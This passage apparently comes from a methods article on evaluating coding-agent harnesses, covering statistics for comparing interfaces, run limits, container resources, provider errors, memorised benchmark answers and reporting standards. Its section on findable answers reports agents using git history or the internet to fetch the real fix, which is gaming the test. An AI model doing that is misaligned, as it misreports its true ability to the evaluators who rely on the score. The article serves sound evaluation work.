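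Testing many components also raises the risk of a false positive. SWE-agent tested eight changes. If eight changes had no effect and each was tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about one in three.

Repeated runs help, but they don't replace additional tasks, because runs of the same task tend to agree. Five runs of 60 tasks are therefore not 300 independent results. For each task, the evaluator should average the runs under each interface, subtract one average from the other, and treat the difference as a single observation. The standard error of the mean difference is then s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of these differences and n is the number of tasks.

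Two methods do not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. A sign-flip test reverses the sign of each task's difference at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. A task bootstrap creates thousands of new task sets, each the same size as the original, by drawing tasks from the original at random and allowing repeats. The middle 95% of the average differences from these sets forms the confidence interval.

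### A comparison that found no clear winner

Mohsen Arjmandi's *Harness or Model?* used both methods to test whether a model does better in its own developer's harness. The study covered 80 private tasks, with two runs per task in each harness. Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex software, and both ran in deepagents, which works with models from many developers.

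| Model | Developer's harness | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

These results don't show that the harnesses are equally good. For Opus 4.8, the interval is consistent with the developer's harness being anywhere from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better. The averages also don't describe ordinary work, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two developers' systems had disagreed in an earlier run. Those tasks made up 30% of the 80 tasks, compared with 9% of the full collection.

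The average for Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from code projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems, which gives about −1.25 points when weighted by the number of tasks. A test of whether the effect differed between the two kinds of task gave p = 0.003, but Arjmandi chose this split after looking at the data. After a correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.10 or 0.013, depending on which other tests the correction included. The pattern is a good reason to run a new experiment with the split fixed in advance, and to avoid applying an average to a different mix of tasks.

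*Harness or Model?* also shows how incomplete logs can undermine an experiment. Its test of a lower cap on tool output length covered only 12 tasks, and the effect on cost was too uncertain to interpret. The logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so nobody could tell whether any output had been long enough for the lower cap to cut it.

### Limits on steps, time and money

The type of limit can favour one interface over another. A step limit rewards commands that do more at once, a time limit penalises slow tools, and a cost limit penalises long output.

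Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code the agent had written by then. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 had produced a passing patch. Eleven of these 22 came from Opus 4.8 in deepagents, which reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's harness reached it once. An earlier plan had counted every timeout as a failure, which would have put Anthropic's harness 5.6 points ahead of deepagents instead of 1.25 behind.

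Both rules are defensible, but they measure different things. Someone waiting for an agent to finish cares whether it stops by itself, but someone who only wants to know whether it can write the fix does not. Evaluators should separately report the success rate and the share of runs that hit a limit.

Low token limits can also lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the narrower cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of the cybersecurity tasks that the leading models could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. More tokens helped little where an agent couldn't check its own work, and on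 the medical benchmark HealthBench every model's performance levelled off within its usual limit.

AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of success against budget. The evaluator can draw it from one set of runs with a high limit, counting every run that had not finished within a given lower budget as a failure at that budget. METR used such a curve to check its comparison of harnesses. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving at 8 million tokens, so METR tried 32 million, and the result barely changed. The curve is only approximate if the harness tells the agent its budget, because an agent told it has a smaller budget might work differently.

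A single score is enough when the curve of score against spending is nearly flat. When extra spending still brings large gains, the measure has to include spending, as METR (2026) also argues in a note. Comparing two interfaces then means plotting both curves, because one interface may score higher at a small budget and lower at a large one.

### Containers and model providers

The computing resources available to an agent can change its score as much as many interface changes do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The success rate differed by 6 percentage points between the strictest setting, which stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous, which had no limit.

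Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success was within the noise, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With more than three times the recommended resources, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models first installed several large Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. A solution using only Python's standard library would have fit in the available memory.

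On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about score differences below 3 points unless the setups match. It also suggests setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops, instead of one number for both. Even careful studies can overlook differences in memory. In *Harness or Model?*, the Codex runs had 4 GB and all the others had 8 GB.

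The connection to the model can also cause errors. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when they were busy. One provider did not receive the requested reasoning level, so it ran the model the same way at all three levels. Anthropic's engineers also noticed scores changing with the time of day, though they did not measure this formally. An evaluator should use the same provider for both interfaces and mix the two sets of runs in random order, so that a temporary problem affects both.

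### Answers the agent can find or remember

Many coding tasks come from public projects, so the real fix can be found online. CAIS found agents using git commands to read later versions of a project, or downloading the corrected code from the internet. This can create a false difference between interfaces, because an agent with a shell can run `git log`, unlike one limited to a restricted set of file tools. In the search experiment by Xue and colleagues, removing the later history eliminated the plain shell's lead.

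CAIS responded by moving the history to a hidden folder, starting a new history with a single entry and blocking GitHub's addresses. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and turns off network access. This is safer because an agent with a shell can search for a hidden folder, and the fix may exist on sites other than GitHub. Fan and colleagues left web search out of their tools for the same reason.

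Cutting off network access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about tasks from SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the problem description and the exact fix. While solving another task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter name from a later version of Django. The tests required that name, but the problem description didn't include it.

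OpenAI also had engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark because of these flaws and the memorised answers.

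Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's ranking for SWE-bench Verified in September 2026 with 97.0%, using mini-SWE-agent. It failed only about 15 tasks, so it must have passed most of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Memorization probably explains part of this result. It may also have raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3% on the public tasks but estimates that about 30% of them are broken.

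Comparing two interfaces with the same model doesn't fully solve this problem. A model that remembers which file to change gains little from a better search tool, so the comparison may underestimate the tool's value on unfamiliar code. A score of 97% also leaves almost no room for improvement. Private or recent tasks of medium difficulty are better for measuring an interface, even if there are fewer of them.

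### What a report must state

Costs need as much care as success rates, because token counts don't always include the same things. Anthropic's count of input tokens leaves out cached text, while LangChain, the framework behind deepagents, includes it. Arjmandi's software added cached tokens to both counts, so it counted them twice for LangChain, and a run with 1,000 input tokens could appear to have 1,950. The first version of the study reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. The corrected estimates are 1.3–1.6 times and 1.2 times. Comparing the recorded total with the provider's bill is a simple way to catch such mistakes.

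Excluding runs can also change a result. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* compared three harnesses but left out the runs in which agents using one of them, Pi, got stuck in endless loops. The researchers disclosed this and expected a fix, but Pi's published figures are better than what its users would have experienced.

To let someone else reproduce a score, a report should state:

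- the exact model version, reasoning level, sampling settings, provider and type of API
- the harness version, with the full prompts, tool definitions, output limits and rules for shortening the history
- whether all models used the same interface, and which tasks the evaluators used to choose or tune it
- the benchmark version and the tasks they left out, with reasons (Epoch AI, for example, runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified)
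- the limits on steps, tokens, time and cost, how many runs reached each one, and whether unfinished work could pass
- the processors and memory for each container, including the point at which it stops
- what the agent could reach on the network and how much of the project's history it could read
- the number of runs per task, and how the evaluators treated crashes, retries and suspected cheating
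- for a comparison of interfaces, how many tasks only one of them solved, with a confidence interval for the difference
- new input, cached input and output tokens as separate totals, with the prices and their date
- the result of every run and, unless the tasks are private, the full trajectories.
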